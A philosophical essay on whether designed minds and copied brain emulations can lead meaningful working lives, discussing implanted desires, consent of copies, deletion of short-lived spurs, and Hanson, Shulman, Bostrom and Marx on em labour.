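Wolf's human counterpart to Otto is a woman whose whole life centers on her pet goldfish. Most of us think something is missing from her life, and Wolf thinks she lacks something worthwhile enough to love.

In her comment, Arpaly offers an explanation without mentioning objective value. She says the normal adult who is completely satisfied by keeping a goldfish "does not exist". Human beings need friends, and need to learn things and get better at them. When someone claims a goldfish meets all her needs, we suspect she is deluded, or so depressed that she has forgotten what satisfaction is like. Arpaly contrasts her with a child with a severe learning disability, who struggles to learn to look after a fish and is proud when he succeeds. The goldfish can give his life meaning because looking after it challenges him and brings other people to see it.

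The psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes a similar point in the same volume. One of his students loved riding, and over the years riding had given her most of her friends and an interest in the history of horses. Haidt calls this "vital engagement", and he thinks people rarely find it in racing lawnmowers. If he and Arpaly are right, human psychology explains our judgments, and we don't need to claim that horses are objectively better than lawnmowers.

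Designed minds let us separate the two explanations. Arpaly's fully satisfied goldfish-keeper may not exist, but a competent engineer could make Otto. The engineer could design him to need no company or give him friends who also sort numbers, make the lists just hard enough to stretch him, and teach him everything about the history of sorting. Otto would then have no unmet needs for us to pity. Many people will still feel that his life lacks meaning, and if they're right, psychology is not the whole explanation.

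That feeling is weaker evidence than it seems, because we learned to judge lives by looking at human ones and may be imagining how bored we would be in Otto's place. But Wolf has a reply that doesn't depend on the feeling. She asks what is so good about doing what is in one's nature, and whether it matters what that nature is. If a customer chose Otto's nature from a list of options, sorting suits Otto because engineers designed Otto that way, and that doesn't show that sorting is worth spending a life on.

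Wolf's argument still has a gap when we apply it to Otto. She uses human needs to explain why people should want meaning. We tend to look at ourselves from outside, and we want to see something that others could appreciate, which is connected with our wish not to be alone. An engineer could build Otto without any of this. Wolf might still say that his life lacks meaning, but she would need another reason to think this should matter to him.

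Wolf also admits that she has no satisfactory account of objective value, which she calls an unsolved problem. She doesn't think a group can settle what is worthwhile by agreeing on it, because if one person can be wrong about value, so can five thousand. A thousand satisfied copies of Otto would therefore add nothing to the case that sorting is worthwhile. She sensibly suggests that if many people have valued something for a long time, it probably has value, since something about it likely engaged them. This rule of thumb fails for minds that somebody built to be engaged. Otto likes his lists because he was built to like them, and he would like them even if they had no merit.

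### An attraction that somebody implanted

Clara did not choose to love curing disease, any more than Otto chose to love sorting. Her makers gave her that love as deliberately as the gods drugged Sisyphus, and some people will feel that this spoils it.

The best argument that a task can still be meaningful to a mind built to want it is that nobody chooses their first desires. A baby does not decide to want company. Later we can choose to cultivate an interest, but only because we already care about something that gives us a reason to, and tracing these reasons back leads to a desire we did not choose. Taylor himself compares natural desires with implanted ones when he says that flying is in the veins of migrating birds just as rolling stones was in the veins of Sisyphus.

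It is also common for someone else to have planned a person's desire. Parents often pay for music lessons because they hope their child will come to love music. Wolf thinks we should expose all children to worthwhile activities that might grip them. If we learned that a cellist's mother had intended her to love the cello from the start, we wouldn't conclude that her playing had less meaning than we thought.

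But a music lesson works differently from a drug. If a child comes to love the music she hears, that is partly because of what the music is like, and plenty of children find nothing to love in it and give up. The substance in Sisyphus's veins made him love rolling stones regardless of what the stones were like, and the gods could presumably have made him love digging holes by the same method. If an attraction would be just as strong however worthless its object was, it seems to be only luck when the object is worthwhile. On this view, meaning requires an attraction that depends on the worth of the task.

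This objection can mean two things. It might mean that Clara would have loved sorting numbers if the engineers had chosen differently. That is true, but the cellist might also have loved something silly if she had grown up in a different family. So this possibility alone can't deprive Clara's work of meaning.

It might instead mean that Clara, as she now is, would go on loving the task even if she found out that it was worthless. Whether this is true depends on what the engineers built her to love. Suppose the firm tells her that river blindness died out ten years ago, and that she has been working on old files. If she loved the work because it saved people's sight, she will be dismayed, and she'll probably ask to work on a disease that people still have. Another mind, Vera, has been producing the same results with the same delight, but she loves the screening procedure for its own sake.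 When she hears the news, she goes back to her files as happily as before.

Before the news, Vera seems to satisfy the Bipartite View, because she found her work fulfilling and it contributed to something valuable. Wolf does not discuss a case like this, but she has good reason to treat Vera differently from Clara, because Vera was never attracted to what made the work worth doing. Vera is better off than the Sisyphus who scared away the vultures, since she knew about the benefit of her work, but that benefit had as little to do with why she kept going as it did for him.

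We shouldn't ask for too much responsiveness. A father may go on loving a son who has turned out badly, and we'd think less of him if he stopped. But the son is still a person worth loving, whereas a cure for a disease that nobody has or could catch again is useless. Even so, Clara might reasonably need time to let go of ten years' work.

Responsiveness to worth is itself something that engineers could implant. They could build Clara to care about people's sight, and to check now and then whether her work was protecting it. Her attraction would then be both implanted and responsive, and there seems to be no good reason to deny that it gives her life meaning. So the mere fact that somebody implanted an attraction doesn't matter to meaning. It matters a good deal whether they left the worker able to notice that the task is worthless, and to care about that. (Whether they respected her autonomy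 is a separate question.)

Employers will not always want to leave this ability in. A hospital has little to fear from Clara, because she would still find its work worth doing if she questioned it. Firms also pay, however, for work that is profitable but not worth doing. One of Wolf's examples of misplaced fulfilment is a new lawyer who believes he is nobly serving justice by defending an unscrupulous corporate client. He might eventually realise his mistake and resign. A firm with such clients, if it could have its lawyers made to order, would be safer with someone like Vera, who loved drafting and never asked what the documents were for.

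## Minds that are copies: inherited aims, consent and being one of many

Ana, the law firm's em, wakes with the original's memories, so she still loves her brother and still means to write a book about tenancy law. No engineer decided what she should care about. If she likes checking leases, she came to like it in the ordinary way, perhaps because her parents once lost their flat over a bad clause. The firm copied her because she already liked the work.

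Choosing whom to copy can achieve much of what design achieves in a mind like Leo. In Hanson's economy one recruit can fill every vacancy, so employers would have good reason to search very hard for the right person, and they would look for more than skill. Slate Star Codex points out that some ems will mind deletion much less than others, and that these ems will volunteer for short tasks that end with it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, similarly expects the best candidates for copying to combine productivity with convenient values and views about personal identity.

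A workforce of ems could therefore be as willing as a workforce of designed minds, even though nobody had altered anyone's wishes. This is reassuring in one respect, because Ana learned to care about leases by seeing what they do to people, so she would probably lose interest in a lease that turned out to be a forgery. But the workers' willingness is poor evidence that the work is acceptable. If a firm interviews ten thousand lawyers, finds one who doesn't mind ending after a day, and makes a million copies of her, a staff survey will show unanimous approval that reflects only one unusual woman's opinion.

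Repeated selection can also become a way of designing workers. Shulman describes trying different kinds of training on thousands of copies, using the best performer as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. After enough rounds, the workers' tastes would come more from the firm's training and selection than from the woman it originally scanned.

### A thousand workers who remember a holiday

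Slate Star Codex gives an example, in the spirit of Hanson's book, of how a firm could offer its ems constant holidays and lose hardly any work. One em, the "trunk", goes on holiday every day. Each morning the firm makes 1,000 copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. At any moment, about 99.9 per cent of the ems are working. Every copy remembers a life of constant holiday and starts work in a good mood.

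When a firm copies a rested worker a thousand times, all the copies remember the same holiday, so the firm pays for one day of leisure per thousand days of labour. Slate Star Codex also mentions speeding a worker up a thousandfold, so that a week's holiday takes about ten minutes. This saves time, but it saves little money if Hanson is right that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to her speed, so copying is cheaper.

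Suppose Ana is the trunk and has spent the last 300 days at the beach. The copy who starts work this morning remembers those days, and her memories are genuine because there was only one Ana until this morning. The copy continues that Ana as fully as the trunk does. *My attitude towards death*, a 2022 blog post, argues that when there are two identical copies of someone, there is no fact about which is really that person. If so, the days at the beach are as much a part of the copy's past as of the trunk's.

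Ana's memories are a bad guide to her future. She remembers waking to a holiday 300 times in a row, but 1,001 women wake this morning with those same memories, and 1,000 of them go to work. If she understands the arrangement, she should give herself about one chance in a thousand of a holiday, even though most people with her record would expect another.

### What a spur can do with a day

A maker can fit a designed mind's desires to its lifespan, but Ana's desires belong to someone who expected to live for decades. Some of them require her to live on, such as her wish to see Lisbon or grow old near her brother. She also wants things that don't require her to be there, such as her brother staying well and the book existing. A spur can still hope for both at midnight, because the trunk shares these aims and will be around to pursue them. Shulman imagines a soldier who would die for her country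 a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects.

A spur's day can also be good. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams together, so she might spend it with colleagues she already knows. If she finds the clause that would have ruined a tenant, she has done something worthwhile for reasons she cares about, and it is still worthwhile after she ends at midnight.

Some goods take more time than she has. She may apologise to a friend but won't see the friendship recover. If she has an idea for the book at three in the afternoon, it will be lost unless the firm lets her pass on a note. Even then, the note would help only if the trunk read it, and reading a thousand notes at a minute each would take nearly seventeen hours of the trunk's holiday.

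Saying that a spur's life lasts a day is also slightly misleading. If Ana's past counts as the spur's own, the spur is a woman of fifty who has already been through law school and spent 300 days at the beach. That makes it easier to see how her life could have meaning. But the firm gets no credit for what happened before it made her, and it still has to justify the one day it added.

The firm could retire her instead of ending her. The *Digital People FAQ* lists temporary copies that run fast and then retire at slow speed. At one-thousandth of normal speed, a day's 1,000 retired spurs would cost about as much to run as one working em. But another thousand would retire every day, so after 1,000 days the firm would be spending as much on retired workers as on working ones. Slowing them to one-millionth of human speed would make the cost negligible, but then an hour of experience would take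 about 114 years. If the em era lasts only the year or two that Hanson predicts, a spur who retired at that speed on the era's first day would experience about a minute of retirement.

### Whether Ana's agreement covers her copies

Suppose Ana reads the contract on Sunday evening and agrees to the arrangement, which starts the next morning. The firm might argue as follows:

1. Ana agrees on Sunday that the firm may copy her, work the copies for a day and end them.
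2. On Monday, each copy has Ana's character and remembers agreeing.
3. Anyone who has Ana's character and remembers agreeing is bound by the agreement, just as Ana is.
4. So each copy is bound by the agreement.

The obvious objection is that the trunk enjoys the leisure while the copy does the work. We don't let people volunteer someone else for a burden they won't bear themselves, and a man cannot agree to donate his twin's kidney. Unlike the twin, who never agreed to anything, the copy remembers signing the contract. If there is no fact about which of them is really Ana, we can't say that the trunk signed it and the copy is a third party.

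What Ana thought she was agreeing to still matters. Suppose the contract had said that 1,001 women would wake up remembering that they had signed it, and that a lottery would decide which of them went to the beach. If Ana would have signed that version, she accepted the burdens as her own. If she signed only because she pictured herself at the beach, she treated the copies as other people, and she could not consent for them.

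Premise 3 also fails because people can withdraw consent. A patient who agrees on Sunday to an operation can refuse it on Monday, even in the operating theatre. If Ana can change her mind, so can her copies. Ana's agreement on Sunday is good evidence that a copy won't object, but it doesn't entitle the firm to end a copy who does. This evidence also gets weaker during the day, as the copy has experiences that Ana had not had when she signed, so it is weakest at midnight, when the firm most needs the copy's consent.

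Shulman mentions a reason for time limits that makes this worse. Copies could agree to be deleted after a short period so that their values would have no time to diverge. A firm that sets the limit for this reason deletes each copy before her values can change enough for her to refuse deletion.

The firm could ask the copies for their consent each evening and keep running any who refused. If it had chosen Ana well, few would refuse, so this should not cost much. But a copy might not answer honestly. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, and to be especially loyal whenever they suspect they are in one. A copy might well suspect that the question is a loyalty test and that her clan's next contract depends on her answer. The original is under economic pressure too. Shulman argues that in a competitive enough market, ems who insist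 on their own survival could not earn the cost of their hardware. Ana may have signed because the lawyers who wouldn't sign were running out of work.

### Forgetting an evening

Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember". According to Shulman, Hanson has also suggested that deleting an em and replacing her with a copy from the night before might be no worse than waking after a drunken party with no memory of it.

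This comparison draws support from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that Relation R, rather than personal identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and overlapping chains of such connections, provided they have the right kind of cause. Karnofsky's *What counts as death?* takes the same basic approach to digital people. Philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey that Shulman reports, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that she dies.

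The survey question is easier than the question about spurs, as Shulman recognises. The traveller's copy remembers her last moments before the journey, but nobody will remember the spur's last moments, and nothing the spur decides at noon will lead anyone to act on Tuesday. The party guest is a little better off than the spur because her own brain wakes up, and it may keep some effects of the evening, such as a vague dislike of someone she met. But almost everything else in the spur's mind also exists in the trunk's. The spur loses a day if she wants somebody with her memories and plans to carry on, but she loses everything if she wants her present experiences to lead to more.

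Two ems who are otherwise very similar might lose quite different amounts at midnight because they want different things. *My attitude towards death* calls it a bit weird that death could be terrible by one person's values and mostly fine by another's. This seems less weird if we think of other losses. A fire that destroys a half-written novel is worse for an author who longed to finish it than for one who had already given up.

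If each spur's day is part of Ana's life, as the party comparison implies, then Ana is not always on holiday. For every day she spends at the beach, she works a thousand days and forgets them. She might be content with that, especially if she enjoys the work. If the spurs are other people, the trunk does have a life of leisure, but a thousand women die every night to provide it. The firm needs the spurs to be Ana for her consent to cover them, so it can't also advertise a life of constant holidays, which she has only if they are other people.

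Even if ending a spur is no worse than forgetting, that doesn't excuse giving her a bad day. Some sedatives can leave patients with no memory of a painful procedure, but a decent doctor still tries to prevent the pain.

### Any of a thousand

Suppose a firm runs many copies of one mind, and copy 412 finds a clause that would have ruined a tenant. If the firm had never started copy 412, copy 413 would have opened the same file and, with the same training and habits, found the clause too. The tenant would have been fine either way, so one might doubt that the work adds any meaning to copy 412's life.

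This doubt sets the standard too high. A lifeboat crew that rescues a swimmer has done something admirable even if another boat was close behind. The standard also has the absurd result that none of the thousand copies contributed anything, because somebody else would have done each one's work, even though together they saved a thousand tenants' homes. It makes more sense to ask what 412 did and why. She found the clause, and she was looking for it because she cared about the tenant.

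If she wanted the tenant to be safe, she should be pleased that 413 was available. She has reason to be disappointed only if she also wanted to be the one who helped. That wish is common and forgivable, but an em will often be unable to fulfil it because she has so many rivals with exactly her abilities.

The position is worse if the firm gives all thousand copies the same lease. Strangers might catch one another's mistakes, but copies of Ana who have had the same night's sleep will mostly miss the same things, so readings after the first few add almost nothing. Those copies are closer to Taylor's prisoners, who dig a hole so that others can fill it in. The copies' work is pointless because it is redundant, and the firm could fix this by giving them different leases.

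How much credit copies can share depends on when they separated. If Ana won a famous case before Monday, every Monday copy can remember winning it and has as good a claim to it as the trunk. But only copy 412 found the clause, so the others can at most be proud of her, as they might be of a sister. Hanson expects clans to pay for young ems to do impressive things that many older copies can then brag about. Older copies descended from the young em are bragging about their own past.

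A spur can also identify with a group. Hanson thinks ems will feel secure in their clans and put more energy into identifying with a particular job and team. Shulman describes a stronger loyalty, in groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism and argues that competition would favour it. A superorganism could handle all its short tasks the way the hospital used its rested surgeon, which Shulman thinks might multiply productivity severalfold. Copies who cared mainly about themselves, by contrast, would prefer to escape.

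People have found meaning in living for a regiment or a religious order, and a copy might find it in living for her superorganism, depending on what the superorganism did. Shulman suggests that billions of copies with the same stable values could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. The copies might be equally devoted in both cases, but on Wolf's view devotion gives meaning only when its object deserves it.

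Shulman also gives a military example of how dangerous this devotion could be. He imagines a power that could destroy its rival, but only by provoking a retaliation that would kill 90 per cent of its own inhabitants. Self-concerned people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could soon replace its losses and so would regard them as no worse than everyday deletion. Because its members would be ready to die, its leaders would lose one of their best reasons for avoiding war.

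### Running the same mind twice

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and he sets aside how many persons there are. His question about experiences would arise for Ana if the firm ran one spur on two computers to guard against hardware faults, giving both identical inputs so that they went through the same states in step.

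Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so we would have no reason on that account not to do it. He also thought the cosmological data of the time made it quite likely that the universe is infinite. In an infinite universe, chance would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were also true, we could never cause a new pain or pleasure, because an exact match would already exist. Duplication allows us to say that we caused a particular pain, although a difficulty remains because adding one pain to infinitely many still leaves infinitely many.

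Zuboff was the only explicit supporter of Unification Bostrom could find. He imagines a surgeon swapping two identical brains on an operating table, piece by piece. You never seem to move across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff seems to conclude that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whatever the swap implies about persons. His reply shows that the swap is no argument against Duplication, though it doesn't refute Zuboff's view.

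Counting the machines does not always tell us how many experiences there are. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire of a computer lengthwise, insulating the halves from each other and then moving them apart. He argues that the second stream begins with the insulation, because that is when each half could respond separately if its inputs were different. So if the firm's backup system duplicates each small component but merges the outputs before the next step, there is still only one stream. Two complete computers that run independently and compare reports at the end of the day would produce two. (Bostrom thinks that imperfect insulation could even produce a fractional number of streams, with no difference in how the experience feels.)

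The dispute matters less once copies diverge. Unification merges only experiences that are exactly alike, so when copy 412 opens one lease and copy 413 opens another, both views imply two streams of experience. The firm therefore can't use Unification to argue that a thousand tedious days count as one.

Running Ana twice in step may double the amount of experience, but it doesn't double everything of value. A second pain seems as bad as the first, and it would be odd to treat pleasure differently, since neither copy enjoys her morning less because the other is having the same one. But the value of their work doesn't double, because if both copies find the same clause at the same moment, they still save only one tenant.

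Divergence also changes what the firm destroys when it ends a copy. If it switches off one of two machines running in step, it stops a stream of experience, but the other machine still has every thought and plan. By midnight, 412 has had thoughts that nobody else has had, which would be lost if the firm ended that copy. Hanson finds it unclear whether em identity fades gradually or in jumps as copies grow apart, but a copy who has lived separately for twenty years is surely someone else, and ending her would be killing her. To make ending a spur as much like forgetting as possible, a firm would keep its spurs very short-lived, but a ten-minute spur would have time to do little more than read a clause or two.

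## Work as a means and work as an end

Before anyone scanned her, Ana's work had value for what it earned her, for what it produced for others, and as an activity. It paid for her flat and her holidays, and it kept some tenants from signing leases that would have ruined them. She also enjoyed working through badly drafted leases, the way some people enjoy crosswords.

Work often has some of these values without the others. A man who nurses his sick father earns nothing and may hate doing it, but he produces something of great value. An advertising director at a cigarette company may earn a fortune and love work that the world would be better without. Earnings also depend on employment, which work in general does not require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* warns against treating the two as the same thing. In employment, a worker sells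 her labour to someone who stands between her and the people who use the results. If Ana checked a lease for a friend, she would be doing the same work without a wage.

### What a wage buys an em

A human worker's wage matters mainly for what it buys outside work, but Ana the em has very little life outside work. If Hanson is right that competition pushes em wages close to the cost of hardware, her pay mostly buys her more running time. If she spends nearly all of that time at work, she is working to pay for more work. Her wage then can't be what makes the work worth doing, though the work may be worth doing for other reasons.

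An em might hope to save for a life after work. Slate Star Codex suggests that thousands of copies could pool their savings and agree that all but one of them, picked at random, will disappear on the day they retire. The survivor would have thousands of times what she could have saved alone. An em who regards all the copies as herself might consider this a good pension, but one who doesn't would almost certainly disappear without benefiting from it. Either way, if an em's working days are worth having, most of their value must come from what she produces or from the work itself.

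### Making and doing

In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates making from doing. Making aims at something apart from itself, as shipbuilding aims at a ship. The end of doing is acting well itself, as when someone tells the truth because it is the honest thing to do. In the first book, he says that when an activity aims at a separate product, the product is by nature better than the activity.

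Checking leases seems to be making, in Aristotle's sense, because it aims at a report. If Aristotle is right that a product is worth more than the activity that produces it, the report is worth more than the hours spent on it. Ana then spends almost her whole life on the less valuable activity, while the firm keeps the report.

The ranking is doubtful, though. People who do jigsaws aim at a finished picture, but they do them to have something to do, and they soon break the picture up. Ana's work also includes doing in Aristotle's sense, because she acts honestly if she tells a client about a clause that her manager would rather she had overlooked. Aristotle insists that neither doing nor making is a form of the other, but one morning's work can contain both. How much doing it contains depends on how the firm designs the job. A spur who marks every clause containing the word "indemnity" has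 few chances to be honest, fair or brave.

### Marx and the worker who feels at home

In the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Karl Marx argues that wage labour alienates workers in four ways. The worker's product belongs to someone else and becomes a power over him. His work is forced and "merely a means to satisfy needs external to it". He is alienated from human nature, which Marx identifies with free, conscious activity, because he has to use that activity just to stay alive. He also becomes a stranger to other people, especially the person who owns what he makes.

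Marx's complaint about the product fits Ana better than it fitted the factory workers he had in mind. He wrote that the worker becomes a cheaper commodity the more commodities he creates, but human wages have mostly risen since then. If Ana does her job well, however, the firm has a reason to order more copies of her, and those copies lower the price of her labour.

The complaint about forced activity fits Ana badly. Marx's evidence for it was that people avoid their work once nothing compels them to do it, and that a worker feels at home only when he is not working. Ana would happily check a lease on a free afternoon. Her happiness is weaker evidence than a human volunteer's would be, since the firm chose her because she enjoys the work. She is also nearly always at work, so she has nowhere else to feel at home. The firm would have to give her time away from work to find out whether she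 would prefer it.

Marx's view of human nature raises a different problem for designed minds. He thought that an animal is its life activity, whereas a human being can step back from that activity and make it an object of will. Beavers build dams only because they or their young need them, while people can build to any standard, including beauty. If Leo wants nothing except checked leases and never steps back from that work, he will not feel alienated, but he will be like the beaver, except that a law firm owns what he produces. Marx would hardly have called that a cure for alienation, since on his account Leo lacks the capacity that wage labour abuses in human beings.

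In notes on the economist James Mill from the same year, Marx describes what work could be like instead. Workers would express their own character in what they made and recognise it there. They would enjoy knowing that they had met another person's need, and that person would come to think of them as part of what completes him or her, so each would confirm the other's communal nature. An em with a long career could have a good deal of this if the firm let her meet the tenants. A spur would have much less, since her report reads like a thousand others and she is gone before the tenant opens it. Marx complains that under private property "My work is not my life", because people work only in order to live. Work takes up almost all of Ana's life, but she may still do it mainly to keep running.

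### Four goods besides money

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, which is about justice in human labour markets, Gheaus and Herzog list four goods besides pay that people want from a job: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. They argue that most people have to spend so much time in paid work that they have few chances to get these goods elsewhere, and that a higher wage can't buy them. The argument is even stronger for an em with almost no free time, because she has to get nearly all of these goods from her job.

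Excellence includes both developing a skill and achieving something with it. Gheaus and Herzog's example of someone with excellence and little else is the young Marx, who struggled with difficult ideas while lonely, unrecognised and unsure whether he would ever contribute anything. Ems should be highly skilled, since employers would copy the best. But Hanson expects the vast majority of working ems to be near the age of peak productivity, so most would be using skills they had already finished developing. A spur can perform superbly for an hour and gain nothing lasting from the practice. Gheaus and Herzog also cite psychological research that links job satisfaction with using varied skills, finishing a whole task and getting feedback, all of which a firm could easily cut from an hour-long job.

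A social contribution does not require much skill. A lonely gravedigger makes one, even if nobody thanks her. In *Good Work*, the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that contributing is a good for the worker only if she values doing so. That would exclude Hugo, who cures river blindness without caring about it, and include Ana, provided that somebody at the end of the chain actually benefits. (An economy could in principle lose its consumers altogether.)

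Gheaus and Herzog define community as doing things together with people in relatively free and equal relationships. They think much of the inequality at work arises because an employee usually needs the job more than the firm needs that employee. This inequality is extreme for an em. If she loses her job, she may be unable to pay for the computer she runs on, and the firm can replace her with someone who has her exact abilities. She could still find community among her colleagues, as people on the same level of a hierarchy sometimes do. Copies of one person would be unusually equal colleagues, although some of us might prefer to work with people less like ourselves.

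Recognition depends on what other people think of one's work, whatever its merits. A comedian can win applause for sexist jokes that he doesn't find funny. A firm could give its ems plenty of recognition through prizes and a wall of portraits, but most of it would go to the clan, because clients who praise "Ana" may have met forty copies of her.

A long-running em in a well-designed job could have all four goods (excellence, contribution, community and recognition) to a fair degree, and a spur could have some of them at second hand. Gheaus and Herzog also discuss things that a job can take away, including discretionary time and time to care for one's family. Better work can't replace these. Even if Ana gets all four goods from a day's work on leases, she doesn't see her brother that day.

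### The contract-drafting em

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, doubts that ems would keep even this much. In his 2016 review of Hanson's book he mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy on the job. Hanson's economy might be expected to delete such a worker. Alexander thinks his employer would just raise his dose of simulated stimulant. Alexander's argument goes roughly like this:

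1. Competition rewards any tweak to an em's mind that makes it more productive.
2. Stimulants without side effects, together with a boss's control over the worker's reward centre, would produce workers who never have, or want, a thought about anything except the task.
3. An economy staffed by such workers would hardly differ from one run entirely by machines.
4. So very little of what we value would be left.

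In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accuses Alexander of valuing only leisure. Hanson thinks this is ironic, because Alexander has a demanding full-time job and writes long, careful essays in his remaining time. Many copies of Alexander, pretty much as he is, would be in demand in an em economy. And since most of the people we celebrate are workaholics, Hanson can't believe that we would find no value in ems equally absorbed in their work.

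Hanson also denies that thoughtless workers would outcompete others, at least in the early em era. People who take breaks get more done, and he doubts that motivation is the only reason. When their minds wander, people notice problems and opportunities that they would miss while concentrating. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships, and love and sex help with that. Evolution kept these habits because they were useful, so he expects employers to repair and reuse them rather than start from scratch.

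Hanson is right that work can be among the best things in a life, but this doesn't answer Alexander's complaint about workers who could not think of anything else. Alexander's essays are also a poor example of such work. A commenter under Hanson's post describes leisure as time to work on whatever one chooses, whether or not anyone will buy it. In that sense much of Alexander's writing was leisure, however hard he worked at it, and it is the kind of activity that would disappear if his employer controlled his reward centre.

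### What we admire in a workaholic

Two cases test Hanson's appeal to admiration. A researcher who spends fourteen hours a day on a malaria vaccine will impress most of us. If another man works just as long, with the same concentration, to make a gambling app harder to put down, we are more likely to regret his diligence. Both are equally absorbed in their work, so absorption alone can't be what we admire.

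Whether the worker had alternatives also matters. If a hospital secretly drugged a nurse so that she could think only about her patients, we would be furious with the hospital, even if we were glad for the patients, and it would be odd to praise her dedication. We would react this way at least partly because she did not choose the drug. The mathematician Paul Erdős chose to take amphetamines for years, worked through most of his waking hours and wrote papers with about five hundred people, and mathematicians revere him. He once gave up the pills for a month to win a bet, found he got no mathematics done, and went back to them.

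This suggests that we admire people who can see other things worth doing and still give most of their time to something that deserves it. Ana could be such a person, but the worker in Alexander's second step could not, because he sees no other possibilities. So our admiration for workaholics supports Hanson's claim about ems who resemble the people we know, but not about the heavily tweaked ones.

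It is little evidence against them either. Admiring someone partly means giving her credit, and an activity such as swimming on a hot day can be good for a person without being to her credit. Alexander also goes too far when he wonders what it would mean for such workers to be conscious, since they do nothing interesting with their consciousness. A toothache isn't interesting, but it matters a great deal to the person who has it. And thinking only about the task need not be dull if the task is rich enough. A mind that thought only about proving theorems would have plenty to think about. Alexander's worry is strongest for jobs like marking the word "indemnity", where the worker has hardly anything to think about and no way to stop.

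### If rest and friendship stopped paying

Hanson defends breaks, daydreams and friends as productive, but his own scenario makes this defence less reassuring. He estimates that a worker loses about 0.1 per cent of her mental performance for each minute of work and recovers about 1 per cent for each minute of rest, so she needs to rest for roughly a tenth of the day. These figures are a good reason to give a human worker coffee breaks, but they are also why Hanson expects many spurs to last only about an hour. Like the hospital with its surgeon, a firm could end each spur when she tired instead of giving her a break.

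Firms could divide up daydreaming in the same way. If wandering thoughts help find hidden problems, a firm might keep a few workers who daydream to find them and many more who concentrate to solve them. Another gap in the argument about relationships is that being good at office politics often helps a worker get ahead of colleagues who just do their jobs, but doesn't necessarily help the employer, who would often prefer to copy one of those colleagues. Teams do need trust, and firms might copy friends together to get it, but they would need only enough friendship to make the team work.

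Another commenter on Hanson's post points out that if researchers produced one em who did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, her copies could displace everybody else's across a whole industry. Perhaps no tweak could both save that processing power and remove friendship, because the parts of a human mind are tightly connected and interfering with affection might well damage judgment. Nobody knows, and Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

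Even if friendship survives among ems only because it is profitable, it could still have more than instrumental value. Parental love exists because it helped our ancestors' children to survive, but parents do not love their children as a means to that end. Two ems could be friends just as fully, even if their employer permitted it for the sake of output. But their friendship would not be secure. If firms found a cheaper way to get the same cooperation, they would stop paying for friendship, even though it would be as good as ever. So Hanson's reply gives us some reason to expect valuable lives in the early em era, but it can't show that those lives would still be valuable once the productive habits had gone.

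### All work and no fun

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how we might lose the things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, dancing, philosophy, friendship and parenting. Our ancestors' liking for these things helped them to survive and reproduce, or at least did them little harm. But conditions may change so that the fittest life is one of "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", spent on improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. In this "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers are conscious, but the world is still terribly impoverished. Bostrom uses the scenario to undermine our confidence that evolution will go on producing things we value, and does not predict that it will happen.

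The scenario depends on how quickly uploads could multiply. Few humans want as many descendants as possible, but uploads could copy themselves immediately, and those who gave up hobbies to make more copies would soon outnumber those who didn't. The uploads who kept their hobbies might die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers but own a shrinking share of everything. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the uploads who gave up hobbies would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

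Dancing well is hard to fake, and like a peacock's tail it shows that the dancer has strength to spare. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this kind of signaling would preserve play among uploads. Much display in nature is about attracting mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. Uploads could also prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them, just as banks today prefer account statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth. And some display is worthless in itself. At ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their wealth.

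Bostrom and Hanson agree more than they seem to. Both think that our habits exist because they were once useful. Hanson expects employers to find it easier to adapt these habits than to replace them, while Bostrom thinks that minds which can be copied and rearranged might have quite different requirements. Hanson's view is more plausible for the first ems, because nobody will understand them well enough to rebuild them, but it becomes less plausible as researchers learn more.

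The scenario's name is slightly misleading, because Bostrom's list of things worth enjoying for their own sake also includes literature and scientific discovery, which are some people's jobs. A world of ems who did nothing but science, and loved it, would be all work and narrow, but much better than the world of the eighth decimal place. Bostrom's scenario is bad mainly because competition has selected the work without regard to whether it is worth doing. He thinks society could change the selection, for example by taxing the drudges and subsidising the others. But any region that did this alone would fall behind regions that did not, so he argues that only a single worldwide authority could sustain this policy.

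### Minds that have only work

Recent writers on work and meaning mostly worry about the opposite case, in which AI takes people's jobs and they have to find meaning elsewhere. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, considers a common reply to this worry. The philosopher John Danaher points out that people already find excellence, contribution, community and status in hobbies and voluntary activities, and thinks these are often better places to look for them than a job. The economist Daniel Susskind argues that many people find meaning in work only because they spend most of their lives doing it. If they spent their time on something else, they might find meaning in that.

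Scripter accepts that work is replaceable in principle, but denies that this helps the people who lose it. In his view, meaning is "thick", in that it comes from projects and identities a person has built up over years. If self-driving lorries suddenly put truckers out of work, a trucker whose whole sense of himself comes from life on the road can't recover it by taking up pottery, however rewarding pottery may be, because he can't simply decide to care about something new. Scripter also stresses that the truckers would lose their jobs in a society that still judges people by whether they work.

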